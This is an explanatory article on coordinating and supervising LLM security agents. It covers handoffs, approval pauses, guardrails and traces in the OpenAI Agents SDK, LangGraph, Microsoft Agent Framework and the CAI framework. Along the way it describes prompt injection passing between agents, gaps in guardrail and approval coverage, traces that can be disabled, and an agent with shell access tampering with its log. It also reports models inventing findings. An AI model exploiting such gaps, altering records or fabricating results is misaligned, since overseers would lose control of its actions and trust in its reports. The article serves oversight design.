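# How LLM agents are coordinated and supervised in security work: handoffs, tracing and human approval

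## Security work and the agents that do it

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it reaches an answer or a limit. Since 2023, researchers and companies have built such agents to look for weaknesses in networks, sort through alarms and help contain attacks. Many of these systems contain several agents that pass work to one another, and the systems differ considerably in how much a person sees or decides. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026, and their counts roughly show what is common and what is rare.

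### The work, and what a mistake costs

The best-known job is the penetration test, an authorised simulated attack to find weaknesses before real attackers do. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes five phases: reconnaissance (what systems exist), scanning (what services they run), vulnerability assessment (which of those might be weak), exploitation (using a weakness to gain access) and post-exploitation, which includes the report to the client. Exploitation turns a suspected vulnerability into a validated finding, one that a working test has confirmed, so the report doesn't rest only on a model's claims.

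Researchers often use capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs) as a stand-in for real systems. Someone hides a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately weak system, and whoever retrieves it has solved the exercise. Scoring is easy, and no business depends on the target. But Nie and colleagues caution that CTFs may reward puzzle-solving that has little to do with breaking into a production system, so a high score is weaker evidence about real networks than it appears.

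Defensive work centres on the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Alert triage is the initial sorting of alerts into false alarms, nuisances and those that need an investigator. Incident response starts when an alert turns out to be real. Responders reconstruct what happened, contain the attack (for example, by disconnecting a machine or disabling an account) and restore normal service. In the research sample that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 25 papers automate simulated attacks from end to end and 17 automate incident response, while only 2 fall under alert triage.

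A programmer can usually discard a coding agent's bad change before anyone runs it. A security agent's mistakes are often harder to catch in time because it acts on live systems. If it wrongly isolates a server, it takes down whatever service runs there. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as leaking a customer's records, and deleted logs may be unrecoverable. Security agents also need to stay within their authorisation. A penetration tester works under an agreement that lists the systems in scope, and a command that is legal against one address can be a crime against another. Only 5 of the 100 papers measured whether the agent stayed within its authorised limits.

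A security agent processes logs, web pages and files that may come from an attacker, who can plant instructions in them for the model to follow (a prompt injection). Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, argue that persistent context and multi-step tool use can amplify a small compromise of this kind until the whole run fails. Even without an attacker, the model can invent a finding that leads to a false alarm or an unsafe patch.

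### The agent loop

Suppose a SOC gives an agent an alert that an employee's account has logged in from Lisbon, where the company has no office. The agent has tools to search the login records, look up the company travel calendar and write a note on the alert. It cannot change anything else.

The program around the model, called the framework, first combines the agent's instructions, the alert and a description of each tool into a text and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request for the framework to run something, in this case a search of the account's logins over the past thirty days. The framework runs the search and adds the result to the text: one login from Lisbon this morning, on the employee's usual laptop.

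The framework now sends the whole text, which has grown longer, back to the model. The model requests the travel calendar, and the framework adds the entry it finds, which shows a conference in Lisbon this week. On the next pass, the model requests a note that recommends closing the alert and cites both records. The framework writes the note and sends the text back again. This time the model returns a plain answer with no tool call, which ends the loop.

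The framework runs every tool call, so it is the natural place for controls. It can refuse a call, pause for human review, or record what happened. An instruction telling the model to stay in scope is weaker because the model may not follow it. Tool calls also add text to the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of the company's coding agent, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window.

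Security automation predates LLM agents. Xu and colleagues trace it back to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which the US defence research agency DARPA had programs find and exploit vulnerabilities on their own. When language models arrived, a person at first did the work that an agent framework does now. PentestGPT, which Deng and colleagues released in 2023, suggested the next step of a penetration test, and the tester carried it out and reported the result back. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) objects that some of the system's success must have come from the human, and that nobody knew how much. By 2025 the tools ran commands themselves. The system in *AutoPentest* (2025) needed a person only to monitor its commands and deny unsafe ones, and CAI, an open framework from the same year, made human oversight optional. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), by Mayoral-Vilches,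 Rass and colleagues, some of whom worked on both PentestGPT and CAI, describes the human role shifting from actor to operator to supervisor. Their benchmark runs allowed an agent up to 245 minutes of computing time on a single challenge, and they report that PentestGPT, as of January 2026, can work without human intervention. Although they are enthusiastic about such tools, they warn against calling them autonomous too freely, because an organisation that believes the label may cut back oversight when it needs it most.

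### Why several agents, and how they share the work

The usual argument for dividing a task starts with the limits of the context window, which were evident in tests that Deng and colleagues ran before building PentestGPT. They tested three models of the time (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard) on 13 practice targets, which they broke down into 182 sub-tasks. Expert testers typed in what the model proposed without correcting its errors, except to adjust commands that suited an older version of a tool. GPT-4 did best, completing 95 of the 182 sub-tasks but only 5 of the 13 targets, so it was much better at single steps than at combining them. Across 195 trials of all three models, the most common cause of failure, with 74 cases, was lost context, because the model carried on without earlier results that had dropped out of the window. The models also tended to focus on the service that had come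 up most recently and neglect the others.

PentestGPT divides the work among three model sessions. One keeps the overview, one writes detailed commands for a single task, and one condenses the output of the tools. The overview is a task tree, a nested list of tasks with attributes such as "completed" or "to do". After every update, a check confirms that only the leaves of the tree have changed, so that a hallucinated result cannot rewrite the plan unnoticed. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly. The often-quoted figure of 228.6% is the comparison with GPT-3.5. Because the design introduced the tree and the separate sessions together, the gain cannot be attributed to dividing the work alone.

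Context windows have grown a great deal since 2023, but the reasoning still holds. A sub-agent, which another agent starts for one part of a task, can read thousands of lines of scan output and return a paragraph, so the full output never enters the context window of the agent that started it.

Specialised instructions are another reason to use separate agents. A single prompt that covers web testing, password policy and report writing is long, and much of it is irrelevant at any given moment. PentestAgent, one of the systems in the survey by Nie and colleagues, has separate agents for gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities and exploiting them, each with its own tools. A separate agent can also be instructed to look for faults in findings it did not produce. Only 15 of the 100 papers give a model an explicit role as critic, verifier or judge.

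Designers also divide work to separate permissions. An agent that processes web pages from strangers does not need to change firewall rules. If the framework gives it only tools for reading, an attacker who plants an instruction in a page cannot use that agent to change the firewall directly. The attacker may still do so indirectly if the agent passes the instruction to another agent with more permissions. Xu and colleagues list the spread of malicious information between agents among the threats to such systems. The protection from separate permissions therefore depends on how well the system checks what agents pass to each other.

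Each handoff can lose information that the next agent needs, so experiments are needed to test whether dividing the work among agents is worthwhile.

Orchestration is the set of rules that determine which agent acts, when, and with what information. Designers mostly use four arrangements. In a *handoff*, one agent transfers control to another, which continues the task. For example, the triage agent passes the Lisbon alert to a specialist in user accounts, and the specialist finishes the investigation and writes the note. In the *manager pattern*, one agent calls others as tools, gets their answers back and keeps control. Here, the triage agent asks the specialist whether the laptop is a known one, then writes the note itself. The choice between these two arrangements determines which agent produces the final answer and what information that answer rests on. *Independent parallel agents* work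 at the same time and exchange nothing until the end. For example, five agents each examine the login records of one office, and a program merges their five lists. In a *fixed pipeline*, the designer sets the order in advance. In a system called Cognitive SOC, one agent classifies an alert, the next gathers evidence about it and the last writes up the incident.

Nie and colleagues use slightly different categories, and a paper can fall into several of them. They found a sequential pipeline in 90% of the papers, parallel dispatch in 18% and a hierarchy, which is close to the manager pattern, in 15%. They did not count handoffs separately. Only 46% of the papers use more than one agent, so at least 44% must describe a pipeline in which a single agent works through a series of stages. The line between one agent and several is partly a convention, since Nie and colleagues count PentestGPT as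 a single agent although it uses three model sessions.

### Three forms of human oversight

When a tester typed every command, human oversight was built in because nothing happened unless a person did it. Once the framework runs the commands, the designer has to add that oversight and choose where in the process to put it.

An *approval gate* is a point where the run pauses until a person or a written policy allows or rejects an action. If the agent in the Lisbon example could also disable accounts, a sensible designer would require approval for that tool but not for the calendar search. A gate can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it slows the run and offers little protection if the approver does not understand the requests or has stopped reading them.

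Under *live supervision*, a person watches the run and can stop it, but doesn't approve each step. This takes less time per action, but the supervisor has to keep up with the machine and notice a problem before it does damage. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare this to aviation and medicine, where automation has increased the demands on operators, who must stay competent to take over systems they rarely control directly. Live supervision and the approval gate sometimes overlap. In *AutoPentest*, commands run automatically, but the person at the screen can deny one.

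*Review of the record afterwards* cannot prevent harm in the run under review, but it gives the reviewer time and a view of the whole sequence, including harm that builds up over many steps that each seem harmless. It depends entirely on what the framework has kept. A trace is a structured record of timed entries, called spans, for model calls, tool calls and handoffs. A transcript is the full text of the run, including the instructions, the model's output, and the tool calls and their results. A reviewer who has only the agent's final report has neither, and must rely on the agent's own account of what happened.

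Very few research systems build in any of this. Nie and colleagues class the systems in 95% of the papers as fully autonomous. In 8%, a person monitors the system or reviews its broad results, and in 5% the system needs human input at particular points, which may be an approval, a clarification or a command that the person carries out. The categories overlap again (PentestGPT falls into both of the human ones), and the 95% figure deserves some caution because the survey's discussion cites fewer than half that many papers as examples. They conclude that "autonomy has outpaced governance", which seems right for research prototypes. It is less certain for systems in daily use, since the sample consists of peer-reviewed papers, many of which test agents in sandboxes or simulations, where an approver would have little to protect. Nie and colleagues accept full autonomy for sandboxed benchmarks,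 low-risk analysis and offline reports. For high-risk actions, they want a review policy and an interface that shows the person the evidence, the uncertainty, the planned action and the alternatives to it.

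## The OpenAI Agents SDK: how handoffs, traces and approval pauses work

The OpenAI Agents SDK is an open-source library for building agents in Python or TypeScript. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* (2025), written when the library was released in March 2025, describes it as the replacement for Swarm, an earlier OpenAI research project. Its design has spread to the security framework CAI, which contains the same handoff code, as Alias Robotics' *Handoffs* shows. Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes a closely related design.

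The SDK runs inside the user's own application. According to OpenAI, the application supplies the tools, stores the state and handles approvals, while the SDK runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. The library still changes quickly. OpenAI (2026) lists version 0.26.0, from 24 November 2026, as the latest. Some changes altered what one agent receives from another or what the trace contains, so anyone reading an old record needs to know which version produced it.

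In a second version of the Lisbon alert, the travel calendar has no entry for the employee, and the login records show her account active at head office in the same hour. This time the team has split the work between two agents. The triage agent can search the login records and the calendar. The investigator can list the programs running on a laptop and cut it off from the network with a tool called `isolate_laptop`. An on-call analyst decides whether to isolate a laptop.

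### How a handoff works

Besides the two searches, the triage agent's tools include `transfer_to_investigator`. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the SDK builds this tool from the investigator agent's name and adds a short description if the designer has written one. A handoff therefore looks like any other tool call to the model, which chooses between specialists based on little more than each one's name and a sentence or two of description.

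The runner, the part of the SDK that executes the loop, handles the call differently from a search. The tutorial *OpenAI Agents SDK* explains that the runner switches to the new agent and its input, then repeats the loop. The next model call is part of the same run but uses the investigator's instructions and tools. The triage agent gets another turn only if the investigator has a tool for transferring back to it.

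A designer can also require the model to fill in fields when it hands off, such as a reason and a priority. The SDK checks these fields against a schema and passes them to a function in the application, which might log them. They don't replace the input the investigator works from or affect which agent takes over. If there are several specialists, each has its own transfer tool, and application code can withhold one of those tools for a particular run.

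### What the next agent receives

By default, the investigator receives everything: the alert, the triage agent's messages, its searches, the records they returned and the handoff call itself. This avoids the loss of information that makes handoffs risky, but it fills the context window. It also means that any instruction an attacker has planted in the records passes from the triage agent, which can only search, to the investigator, which can take machines offline.

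To trim the history, the designer writes an input filter, a function that receives the conversation and returns an edited version. According to *Handoffs*, the corresponding page for Python, the filter receives the conversation from before the run, the items from earlier turns of the run, and the items from the current turn. Another field lets the filter give the next agent a shortened version of the current turn while the stored session keeps the full one. That option suits security work because a reviewer can still find what the filter hid from the model.

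The SDK includes a filter that removes all tool calls from the history. It would be a poor choice in the laptop case because it would also remove the login records. The investigator would then have to search for them again, if it has the tool, or rely on whatever the triage agent wrote about them. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* also lists a fix in version 0.13.0, from March 2026, for a bug that made the filter leave reasoning items and MCP items in the history. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to models.

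An input filter on an individual handoff overrides a filter for the whole run, so a team that strips customer data with a run-wide filter loses that protection at any handoff that has its own filter. Input filters don't work when OpenAI's servers manage the conversation history.

The default has changed twice. Version 0.6.0, in November 2025, started packing the earlier conversation into a single message for the next agent. Version 0.7.0, in January 2026, went back to passing the original turns and made the packed form optional. If an application upgraded through both versions, its investigator would have received evidence arranged differently in December than in February, even if the application's own code hadn't changed.

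### The manager pattern in the same library

In the SDK's manager pattern, the triage agent calls the investigator as an ordinary tool, and each call starts a nested run. The investigator begins without the login records unless the triage agent copies them into the question. The triage agent then writes the final note from the investigator's summary, without seeing the list of programs. An advantage of the handoff version is that the agent that examined the laptop also writes the note.

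OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends starting with a single agent because every split adds prompts, traces and places where approval may be needed. It offers no measurements to support this, though the reasoning is plausible. One good reason it gives for a split is to isolate capabilities, as in the laptop example, where only the investigator can take a machine offline.

A beta multi-agent feature in OpenAI's Responses API doesn't preserve that separation. A root agent starts sub-agents and writes the final answer, as in the manager pattern, but all the sub-agents share the tools available to the request. This arrangement can save context, but it can't keep a dangerous tool away from the agent that processes untrusted text.

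### Which checks run at which agent

In the SDK, a guardrail is an automatic check that can stop a run or block a step. It may be a few lines of code or a call to a small, cheap model that classifies the text. A designer can attach guardrails to the user's input, the final output or an individual tool. Where the guardrails run determines whether any of them checks the investigator.

According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. In the laptop example, an input guardrail on the investigator that rejects cases involving machines outside the company would never run, because the triage agent came first. An output guardrail on the triage agent wouldn't run either, because the investigator writes the final note. An output guardrail on the investigator would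 run, but it would check only the note, after the laptop is offline.

So the isolation itself goes unchecked unless the team attaches a guardrail to the tool. A tool guardrail runs on every call to its tool, whichever agent makes the call. Before the call, the guardrail can allow it, skip it and send the model a message, or halt the run. After the call, the guardrail can only replace the output or halt the run, which can hide a password in a result but is too late to prevent an isolation. OpenAI recommends placing validation next to the tool that has the side effect rather than relying on agent-level checks.

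By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the agent may already have run tools when the check fails. A blocking guardrail makes the agent wait for the result. For a triage agent that only searches records, the parallel default leads to at most a few needless searches. Blocking is safer for a first agent that can change something. *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*, the release notes for a version from April 2026, lists a fix to stop tool execution in streamed runs once an input guardrail has failed.

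According to the Python page *Guardrails*, tool guardrails apply only to function tools, which the developer writes as ordinary functions. They don't cover the handoff call, OpenAI's hosted tools (such as web search) or the built-in tools that run shell commands, edit files and operate a computer. This is a large gap for a penetration-testing agent, which often does most of its work through a shell. Arcjet, a security company that compares the guardrails with its own product, reports that they were later extended to tools from local MCP servers.

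Approval gates reach further, as *Human-in-the-loop*, the SDK's guide to approvals, makes clear. The table combines the two sets of rules.

| Kind of call | Tool guardrail | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Function written by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Another agent called as a tool | Not directly | Yes |
| Handoff to another agent | No | Not listed |
| Shell command or file edit with the local built-in tools | No | Yes |
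| Shell command in a hosted environment | No | No |
| Tool on a local MCP server | If configured | Yes |
| Tool on a hosted MCP server | No | Yes |

For authorised security work, OpenAI describes a stricter procedure. Before each sensitive call, the application compares the target, action, arguments, calling identity and time with the written scope of the engagement. A separate reviewer or policy program receives the exact proposed action and only the context it needs. It denies anything out of scope and pauses ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person to decide. If the review times out, the action is denied. Limits on the network, file system and accounts apply independently of these checks, so they still hold if the reviewer wrongly approves an action. Applications built with the SDK do not inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so their developers have to build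 this procedure themselves.

### The approval pause, step by step

The Python version of the SDK has supported approval pauses since version 0.8.0, released in February 2026 (release notes, *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*). The designer can require approval for every call to a tool, or supply a function that inspects the arguments and decides case by case. For example, a team might let the investigator isolate spare test machines freely but require approval to isolate an employee's laptop.

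At 02:31 the investigator has found an unfamiliar program on the employee's laptop, and its model requests `isolate_laptop` for machine LT-204. The tool is marked as needing approval, and the runner finds no existing decision on this call, so it stops without running the tool. The application gets back an incomplete result. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that the final answer may be empty at this point because the run has not finished. The result contains a list of pending calls, each with the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, and a state object from which the run can continue.

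The pause always appears on the outermost run, even if the tool belongs to an agent reached through a handoff or nested inside another agent, so the application only has to check there. It can then save the state to a database, message the analyst and shut down. When the decision arrives, the application loads the state, marks the pending call as approved or rejected, and resumes the run. It has to restart with the triage agent because the run began with that agent, even though the investigator is the one that continues.

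If the analyst approves, the runner executes the call with the arguments the model wrote at 02:31. The investigator's model then receives the result and writes its note. The pause itself does not update the request, even if a colleague has given the employee a replacement laptop in the meantime.

If the analyst rejects the call, the tool doesn't run and the model receives a rejection message in place of the result. The analyst can use that message to explain, for instance, that the laptop is running payroll and that the investigator should recommend ending the account's sessions instead. The run then continues. The model may follow the advice, but it may also request the same call again or use another tool with a similar effect that nobody marked as requiring approval.

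To avoid repeated questions, the application can apply a decision to the rest of the run. The decision then covers every later call to the same tool, whatever the arguments. An analyst who chooses "always approve" for isolating LT-204 therefore also approves isolating any other machine that the investigator names later in that run, including a server. Approval per call is the only sensible setting for a tool like this one.

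When a run is saved during a long wait for approval, the saved state includes the application's own context data, so any password in that data is also stored in the database. *Human-in-the-loop* advises developers to keep secrets out of the context unless they mean to store them. The agent's prompts or tools may also change before someone answers the request, so the same guide suggests saving a version marker with the state so that the matching code can resume it. Less than two weeks after the approval feature arrived, *pypi openai-agents 0.9.1* listed a fix to preserve approvals pending inside nested agents when the state is saved and reloaded.

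The application must supply much of what makes an approval meaningful. The pending item contains the requested action but not the reasons for it, so an analyst who gets only the default fields sees the investigator's request to isolate LT-204 but not the second login or the unfamiliar program. The documented flow has no deadline, so a team that wants silence to count as a refusal must build that into the application. Among other products, AgentField gives a request an expiry time, and Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* demonstrates a pause whose time limit still applies after the program crashes.

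### The trace that the run leaves

A trace in the SDK covers one complete run, unless the developer groups several runs together. It has a name, an identifier, optional metadata and an optional group identifier that links it to other traces from the same conversation. Each span in the trace has a start time, an end time, the trace's identifier and the identifier of a parent span, which places it in a tree. According to *Tracing*, the Python guide, the SDK by default creates a span for each agent's work, each model call, each function call, each guardrail and each handoff.

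Somewhat simplified, the laptop case produces this tree:

- Trace: login alert
  - Agent: triage
    - Model call: requests a search of the login records
    - Tool call: `search_logins`, which returns two logins in the same hour
    - Model call: requests `transfer_to_investigator`
    - Handoff: triage to investigator
  - Agent: investigator
    - Model call: requests the programs running on LT-204
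    - Tool call: `list_programs`, which returns one unfamiliar program
    - Model call: requests `isolate_laptop` for LT-204
    - *Pause, 02:31 to 02:52, with no span for the decision*
    - If approved: the isolation runs, and a model call writes the note
    - If rejected: no isolation, and a model call that includes the analyst's message

After a handoff, the triage agent and the investigator appear side by side in the trace tree. Under the manager pattern, the investigator's branch would appear below one of the triage agent's tool calls, so a reader can tell from the tree which pattern the designer used.

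The model-call spans store the full input and output, and the function spans store the arguments and results, so a reviewer can check what evidence the investigator had when it requested the isolation. No default span records an approval, so the reviewer has to infer it from a gap in the timestamps and the fact that the tool ran afterwards. A policy program that approved everything automatically would leave much the same trace, with a shorter gap. Developers can add custom spans to the SDK's traces, and an approval is an obvious one to add.

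OpenAI also offers a hosted service, the Agents API, in which it runs the loop. OpenAI's guide *Tracing* includes a recorded example in which a root agent and two sub-agents worked for 1 minute 37 seconds. The trace contains 3 agent spans, 11 model calls and 10 tool calls. Judging by the tools' names, 6 of the 10 tool calls were for coordination: two started sub-agents, three waited for them and one sent input. The root agent used about half of the 252,468 tokens, the units of text in which providers measure usage. The example shows that a trace can reveal how much extra work comes from dividing a task, but one example can't establish how much is typical.

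The same guide describes limits of these traces. The result panel for an MCP tool can be empty even when the tool returned a result, because the service stores those results elsewhere in the span. A blank token count means the number is unknown, not zero. The service builds traces only after a turn ends, so they are unsuitable for live supervision. For that, it provides a separate stream of events while the agents work.

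### From a debugging trace to an audit record

A missing entry in a debugging trace delays a developer who is trying to find out why a run went wrong. An audit record has to withstand scrutiny from someone who doubts the developer's account, such as a regulator asking who took a laptop offline and why. The SDK's traces are good material for an audit record, but they fall short of one in several ways.

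The trace may be incomplete. Tracing is on by default, but a developer can switch it off for a single run, in code for the whole program, or through an environment variable. Another setting removes inputs and outputs, so the trace shows that `isolate_laptop` ran but not on which machine. Tracing is unavailable to organisations that use OpenAI's service under a Zero Data Retention policy, which forbids the company to keep their data, and these organisations probably have the most sensitive systems. The SDK also sends spans in batches every few seconds, so a crash before a batch is sent could lose the latest ones. Developers can force the SDK to send them immediately at the end of a task.

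Traces can be incomplete. The release notes for version 0.9.1 list a fix that made the shell, file-editing and computer tools produce function spans. Traces from earlier versions lacked those spans, so a reviewer who counted the tool calls in an old trace could have missed every shell command. The safest way to check that a trace is complete is to compare it with a second record, such as the log kept by the system that cut LT-204 off from the network. An isolation that appears in that log but not in the trace counts as a finding.

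Someone may also change the record. The documented fields of a trace contain no signature or checksum that would expose a later edit. To address this, developers can attach a processor, which is code that, according to OpenAI's documentation, is notified whenever a trace or span starts or ends. The processor can immediately copy each entry to a store that accepts additions but no changes. The agents should not have access to that store, because an agent with a shell on the machine that writes the log can, in principle, interfere with the log. Developers should also be careful to *add* the processor, because a different function with a similar name replaces the existing processors and stops traces from being sent to OpenAI.

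Identity is perhaps the largest gap. The trace names the agent as "investigator", but an auditor also needs to know which account the isolation tool used, on whose behalf the run started and who approved it. The documented call for approving an action takes the pending item and, optionally, an instruction to make the decision permanent, but has no field for the approver. The application therefore has to record who clicked the button, either in the trace's metadata or in an extra span. AgentField's product, by contrast, stores each decision with a time and the reviewer's identity. Both approaches can identify an individual approver only if the team doesn't share one login.

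The team also has to decide how long to keep traces. Intrusions can be discovered months later, when a short-lived debugging trace may already have been deleted. But a complete trace is sensitive. The one in the example contains an employee's movements and the contents of her laptop, and another might contain passwords. A reasonable compromise is to keep the actions, decisions and identities for a long time, and to keep the full text for less time with tighter access controls. The team has to set this up in its own store.

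Many security teams already collect traces of ordinary software in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. Its conventions for generative AI name the span for an agent's run `invoke_agent`, the span for a model call `chat` and the span for a tool call `execute_tool`. Field names begin with `gen_ai`, and one field holds a conversation identifier that Sentry, a monitoring company, uses to group the spans of one conversation. With these common names, a SOC can search the investigator's actions alongside the logs of the machines it acted on. OpenAI's hosted service can export its traces in OpenTelemetry's format, and Elastic, whose search software many SOCs use, records its own agents' runs as OpenTelemetry traces.

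Systems that use the common names can still record different things in their traces. Cloudflare's agent framework Think leaves out message text and tool arguments unless the developer asks for them. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, a package that connects the SDK to the standard, records prompts and answers unless the developer switches this off. As a result, one system's trace might show which laptop the agent isolated while another's does not. Recording everything can also expose sensitive data. Sentry's *Data Privacy* warns that the company's automatic removal of passwords and card numbers does not, by default, cover the fields for prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs.

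### Saved state and pauses in LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework

Frameworks define a pause differently, which affects both safety and the record. AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, from a project that connects agents to user interfaces, begins by noting that there was no standard way to handle approval pauses across frameworks. In the OpenAI SDK, the application receives a state object when a run pauses, and the same run continues from that object.

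LangGraph, an open framework from the company LangChain, saves more often. The designer lays out the work as a graph of steps. If the designer adds a component called a checkpointer, LangGraph saves the state under a conversation identifier as the graph moves from step to step. An approval pause is therefore one of many saved points. After a crash, the work can continue from the last saved point, and a reviewer can look at earlier states as well as the latest. However, as of LangGraph's 1.0 release in October 2025, a resumed step starts again from its first line. If one step isolates the laptop and then pauses for approval to email the employee, approving the email isolates the laptop a second time. To avoid this, the designer has to put the pause before the action or put the two in separate steps.

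In Microsoft Agent Framework, a run ends when it needs an approval. The response contains an approval request instead of a final answer, and the application sends the decision in a new run on the same session, as Microsoft's tutorial describes (Japanese edition, *人間が介入する承認を伴う関数ツールの使用*). AG-UI's *Interrupts* follows the same model. The session therefore carries the history across the pause, and an auditor who wants the full record of one isolation has to join two runs. The application must also check for approval requests after every run until it has answered all of them.

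Mistakes in this code can go unnoticed because a tool that runs without approval, or runs twice, may not produce an error. *Human-in-the-loop approvals* (2026), a guide for developers using Microsoft's framework, therefore asks them to test three outcomes after every change. In the laptop example, an approval should isolate the laptop exactly once, a rejection should leave it connected, and a later message in the same conversation should not isolate it again.

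## CAI: an open framework for security agents

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a general library, so a security team must supply its own scanners and decide what its agents may do with them. Cybersecurity AI (CAI) comes with security tools and ready-made agents for attack and defence. Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that protects robots from cyberattacks, released it in April 2025 as open-source software, free for research. The European Innovation Council gave about €2.5 million to the robot-security project that helped fund CAI.

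*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework and tests it against human competitors. The paper reports that the framework was 11 times faster than the best humans and argues that it works best when a person steps in at the right moments. The experiments support the first claim only in part and don't test the second.

### What CAI consists of

The design borrows from Swarm, the SDK's predecessor, and handoffs are tool calls in CAI too. The built-in tools run Linux commands, execute code, search the web and open encrypted connections to other machines. The Linux tool can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it, so permissions attached to whole tools, as in the laptop example, would control little in CAI. A useful check has to examine the command itself.

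Alias Robotics' *Architecture*, an undated page of the project's documentation, describes input and output guardrails. Input guardrails check the text that reaches an agent for planted instructions, including ones disguised with look-alike letters. Output guardrails decode common encodings, then check for dangerous commands before they run. A single environment variable can turn the guardrails off.

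CAI's tools can also be a weak point. GCVE's *Cybersecurity Ai*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a critical flaw (9.7 out of 10) in CAI's tool for running commands on remote machines. The flaw allowed command injection, in which a program runs text as a command when it should treat it as data. This is a particular concern for an agent that collects text from hostile systems.

CAI's term for an arrangement of agents is a *pattern*. Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues (2025), in *CAI Fluency*, the framework's manual, define it as a tuple of five parts, AP = (A, H, D, C, E):

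- A is the set of agents.
- H: A × T → A is the handoff function. It takes the current agent and a task and returns the agent that gets the task.
- D: S → A is the decision mechanism, which picks the agent that acts next from the state of the system.
- C: A × A → M gives the messages that pass between two agents.
- E: A × I → O describes how an agent turns its input into output.

The manual derives nothing from this definition, so the definition serves mainly as a checklist. H and D overlap because both determine which agent works next.

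Most of CAI's patterns are variants of the arrangements described earlier. In a *swarm*, agents hand tasks to one another and none is in charge. CAI also has hierarchies, sequential chains and parallel agents. Two less common patterns are the *auction*, in which agents bid for a task and a deciding agent picks the winner, and the *recursive* pattern, in which one agent keeps revising its own output. Even in a swarm, the designer decides which agents can hand tasks to which. In the manual's example, a planning agent can hand over to an attack agent, which can exchange control with a specialist in domain and email records. The code gives neither the attack agent nor the specialist a way to return control to the planner.

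CAI divides work into interactions and turns. In an *interaction*, one agent reasons once and then calls zero or more tools. A *turn* consists of one or more interactions and ends when the active agent judges that there is nothing more to do, or when a person steps in. A user who doesn't interrupt therefore gets control back only at the end of a turn, which may contain dozens of commands.

The manual describes traces in the OpenTelemetry format, which users view in Phoenix, an open-source program. However, the *Architecture* page warns that tracing is "still in progress". Alias Robotics' product page, *CAI*, says that every action produces auditable evidence. A team that needs an audit record should test whether the version it intends to use produces one.

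### One agent finds a flag and another checks it

The manual illustrates handoffs with a CTF exercise. A CTF agent looks for the flag and has a tool called `transfer_to_flag_discriminator`. The tool passes control to a second agent, the flag discriminator, with instructions to check whether the flag is correct. If the first agent also has the Linux tool, which the printed code leaves out, a short run might look like this:

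1. The CTF agent scans the target and finds a file server.
2. It reads a file there, and the text contains something that looks like a flag.
3. It calls the transfer tool, and control passes to the flag discriminator.
4. The flag discriminator reads the conversation, gives its verdict and calls no tool, so the turn ends.

The run has four interactions and one turn. It uses the second agent because models sometimes report flags they have invented, a problem that occurs in several frameworks.

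According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the handoff ensures proper segregation of duties and uses the strengths of different models. But in their code, both agents take their model name from the same setting, so by default a model checks its own work. The flag discriminator has no tools, so it can't submit the flag to a scoring server or repeat the command that produced it. It can detect that the flag never appeared in a tool result, but only if it receives the full conversation. The transfer function also has no field for the flag.

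If the flag discriminator rejects the flag, it can't send the CTF agent back to work because it has no handoff to that agent. The exercise would then end without a flag, even if the rejection was correct. A designer who wants a validated finding would have to add a handoff back to the CTF agent and a tool that tests the flag.

### Four levels of autonomy, later six

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues rank security software by which phases of the work it can carry out itself. Their examples include Metasploit, a long-established toolkit for penetration testers, and two research systems, AutoPT and VulnBot.

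| Level | Plan | Scan | Exploit | Mitigate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | No | No | No | No | Metasploit |
| 2. LLM-assisted | Yes | No | No | No | PentestGPT |
| 3. Semi-automated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4. Cybersecurity AIs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CAI |

The scale is based on how many phases a system covers and does not specify how much a person decides within each one. The same paper can therefore describe level 4 as having "full autonomy" and call CAI semi-autonomous. Two months later, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) added a level 0 for work without any tools and a level 5 for full autonomy, which no existing system reaches. Levels 4 and 5 cover the same four phases and differ only in whether a person is needed.

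The case for stopping short of level 5 rests partly on XBOW, a company whose AI penetration tester topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting bugs to companies. XBOW advertised that its system needed no human input, yet its security team reviewed the reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches argues that anyone with a veto is part of the system, even if they use the veto only after the agent has finished. XBOW also used programs to confirm findings, for example by checking in a real browser whether a suspected attack worked. Mayoral-Vilches thinks such programs reduce false alarms but can't settle unusual cases or make decisions with legal and ethical consequences, such as how to disclose a critical vulnerability.

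That last argument seems the strongest, because it would still hold if the models stopped making mistakes. The XBOW example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company said it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, and we don't know how many errors the reviewers caught.

The project's descriptions of CAI have given human intervention a smaller role over time. In April 2025, the project called human intervention a "critical cornerstone" of CAI's design. By November, *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), a report on an industrial security competition, described the framework as fully automated with optional supervision. In February 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote that CAI's agents operate end to end without human intervention.

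### An interrupt is not an approval gate

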